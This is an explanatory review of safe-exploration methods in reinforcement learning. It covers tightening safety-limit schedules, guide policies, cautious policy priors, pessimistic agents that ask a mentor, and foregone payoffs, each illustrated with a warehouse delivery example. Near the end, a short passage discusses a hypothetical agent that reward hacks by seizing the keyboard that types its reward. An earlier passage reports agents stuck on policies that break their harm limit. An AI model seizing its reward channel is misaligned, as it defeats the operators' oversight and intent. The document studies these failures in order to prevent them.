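In a small grid world, the agent had to cross a river with a safety limit of five steps in the water. The direct route took exactly five. When the limit applied from the start of training, both algorithms produced agents that never left their starting square, probably because clumsy early crossings exceed the limit, so the agent learns to avoid the river before it learns to cross it efficiently. When the limit started higher and tightened on a fixed schedule, both algorithms found the direct route.

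A second grid had a way around the river, and the limit was one river square. Agents under the strict limit found the way around, while agents with a fixed schedule ended up breaking the final limit. They had probably learned to go through the water while the limit allowed it, and could not change routes once it tightened. This is a rare experimental case of an agent stuck on a policy that exceeds its harm limit, caused by too much early freedom.

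With a more flexible schedule, both algorithms found the way around the river. This schedule sets each new limit only after the agent's reward and cost have stabilized, and places it slightly below the agent's current cost. If the agent has settled on a policy that exceeds the current limit, the schedule adds random noise to the agent's actions to help it find another policy.

Shperberg and colleagues then trained a simulated car in three crowded Safety Gym tasks: pushing a box, reaching a goal and pressing buttons. Each run lasted ten million steps, the last 5% under the full limit, and they ran each combination five times. The table shows how much more reward these agents earned than agents trained under the strict limit throughout.

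| How the limit tightened | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential schedule | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Cosine schedule | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Linear schedule | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Flexible schedule | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The final policies had about the same safety cost as those from strict training. PPO-Lagrangian policies met the final limit and CPO policies exceeded it, whether or not training had started with a looser one. A short paper of the same name (2023) had already reported higher rewards at similar safety cost for CPO on the button task.

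The extra reward came with more unsafe events during practice. Shperberg and colleagues bound the total cost for CPO with a linear schedule. If the limit falls steadily from 15 to 3 over 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 9,000 plus an allowance for CPO's errors, compared with 3,000 plus a similar allowance under the strict limit. The higher total is acceptable in a simulator or in warm water, but not where each unit of cost is an injury.

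In the warehouse example, practicing in a simulator would let the agent try the longer route and learn that it now earns more than the shortcut. But if the designers left pedestrians out of the simulator, cutting the corner would look harmless, and more practice would only make the agent better at it.

### A guide that takes over

Practice can also produce a separate policy that protects a learner in the real environment. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) call this policy the *guide* in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*. They train it in a controlled setting that signals unsafe events but gives no reward for the eventual task. They reward the guide for exploring widely instead, and it learns to do so without causing much harm. The same guide can then help learners with different tasks.

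The learner, or *student*, controls each episode until the first unsafe event, when the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student also earns a bonus for actions the guide would be likely to choose. The weight of this bonus rises and falls with the penalty on unsafe behavior, so it is high while the student is unsafe and fades as the student becomes safe. A fixed KL penalty would keep the student close to the guide even after the student no longer needed that protection.

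The tests used three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten runs each. The easiest had one fixed hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase, all in new positions each time. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the safety limit early in training, and in the hardest task they never got within it. Training an agent to explore safely and then simply giving it the new task did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse.

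With the guide as a rescuer, average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks. The only other method that did so used an expert already trained on the target task. The student quickly reached similar rewards without such an expert, and unlike the rival method's learner, it could then act safely on its own. Unsafe events could still occur during training, because the guide steps in only after one has happened. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that the method "almost completely" prevented violations.

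Further tests on the easiest task showed what the student needed from the guide:

- When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student never learned a good safe policy.
- When only the student acted, it learned about as well as with the full method but broke the limit at first.
- A guide trained without the reward for covering ground was safe but stayed in a small area, and its student took longer to learn.

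The first result matters most for entrenchment. Although the guide had explored widely, its safe data did not replace the student's own attempts.

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled setting will be safe in the real one if actions have the same expected costs in both and the practice limit is no looser than the real one. They acknowledge that the guide may not help if the costs change. They also leave the guide's training out of the comparison, arguing that many later tasks can share it. In the warehouse, a guide trained on an empty floor might steer through the pedestrians' corner, and the student would then earn the imitation bonus for doing the same.

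### Starting from a cautious policy

Many developers already have a policy that is safe but performs poorly, perhaps from a simulator or old records. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy, which they call a *prior*, as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent take a new action only if

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior < limit

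The prior policy takes over when the agent's estimate of total cost, including a margin for uncertainty, exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It estimates that trying a new action and then following the prior policy would add 3, and it allows a margin of 4 for uncertainty. The total is 11, so the prior policy takes over. If better information later cuts the margin to 2, the total falls to 9 and the agent may try the action.

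The margin can shrink before the agent ever tries the action. SOOPER learns a model of the environment from every episode, assuming that similar situations behave similarly. It also gives the agent a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, even if their rewards look low.

The agent then practises inside this model, where unsafe actions do no harm. An imagined run ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there, so it earns more by finding a route it can safely complete itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, agents on two tasks kept incurring high safety costs. With the early endings in place, the agent relied on the prior less and less.

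Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the total reward lost, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This guarantee is stronger than SafeOpt's, which covers only settings reachable from the starting point, but it requires stronger assumptions. The prior must meet the limit in every version of the environment the agent considers possible, and the real environment must be one of those versions. The prior must also be cautious from any situation where it might have to take over.

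The main experiments covered five simulated tasks, with five runs each, in environments that differed from the one that had produced the prior. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. The team then used it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the prior's reward, and had stayed within its safety limit throughout.

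In another test, three priors with different degrees of caution all led to the same high performance, which is good evidence that an overcautious starting habit need not last. A prior can also guide exploration. When the researchers halved the size of a target, agents that learned from scratch could not solve the task within 200 episodes, but SOOPER could when it started from a prior trained on the larger target. A fallback that simply braked was also safe, but learning was slower.

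None of these priors was harmful, so the experiments do not show what would happen in the warehouse. If the prior imitates the drivers, the agent could still discover the longer route, which is an advantage over learning from records alone. But whenever the agent is too uncertain, the prior takes over again and cuts the corner. This may break the limit the prior is supposed to guarantee if the cost signal counts near misses, and if it does not count them, the check cannot detect the danger.

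### Asking a mentor

An agent can also hand over individual decisions to a person. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent that does this when its own prospects look poor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses as follows:

1. It gives each possible model of the world a probability, based on how well the model fits everything so far.
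2. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a chosen share β of the total, for example 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case, meaning the highest value in whichever of those models is least favourable to it.
4. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
5. It asks the mentor to act if the mentor's value beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

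Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent asks the mentor when the margin is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem shows that if an event within a broad class has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers never described the event.

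The proof uses a kind of model that would trap a greedy learner but keeps a pessimistic one away from disasters. For any event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another policy or asks the mentor.

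The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the theorem fails for a given event is at most

(1 − β) ÷ initial probability of the decoy model

If that initial probability is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period can help, because it raises the probability of models that fit the real world.

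The theorem applies to helpful events as well as harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter also prove that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. In the warehouse, if the mentor always cuts the corner, a highly pessimistic agent will almost certainly never try the longer route. A mentor who occasionally takes that route could supply the missing evidence. Similarly, Li and Shi's agent needed only one worked example to learn to read the access file.

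The agent can improve on how often its mentor takes each action. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But because the agent asks the mentor for help less and less often, a mentor who notices a flaw late may have few chances to demonstrate the alternative.

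Pessimism might also discourage reward hacking. Suppose two models of the world both fit the past data. In one, reward is the operators' satisfaction, and in the other, it is the number that someone types at a keyboard. An agent that kept both models would value seizing the keyboard at the lower of their two estimates, which is presumably small. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument. They also don't test their formal results in experiments or estimate how long learning would take, and nobody can run the full agent except with very simple sets of models.

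### Hearing what other choices paid

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent its *foregone payoff*, which is what it would have received from the action it didn't take. People often learn foregone payoffs by watching someone else make the other choice.

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows mathematically that a learner with no dislike of risk may come to prefer a certain payoff to an uncertain one with the same average, even if it follows the best possible learning policy. The model also implies that learners become more willing to take risks when they also see the payoffs of options they did not choose.

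For example, one option always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner tries the uncertain option and keeps choosing it until that option's average reward falls below zero, then switches to the certain option for good. Half of these learners switch after one trial, and about 92% have switched within 100. Eventually all of them switch, although the two options have the same expected reward.

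Now suppose every learner that gives up the uncertain option still sees what reward the option would have given. The option's average can then recover, and the learner can return to it. At any time, about as many learners will have a positive average for the option as a negative one, so the bias disappears. Likewise, a delivery robot that abandoned a safer route after an early collision could correct its estimate if other robots kept using the route and reported their collisions.

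Such reports can mislead when actions have delayed effects. *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010) finds that when a choice also affects later rewards, information about forgone rewards can make people's decisions worse. Seeing an immediate reward they missed can draw people away from a better long-term plan. A child who scoots and watches a friend's first attempts at pedalling will mostly see falls. To judge pedalling fairly, the child would have to keep watching until the friend learns to ride.

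Somebody also has to take the other action. If every driver in the warehouse cuts the corner, there will be no reports about the longer route unless they come from another warehouse. If those reports give only delivery times, the longer route will look worse than the shortcut, and the agent will have more evidence for the habit that endangers people.
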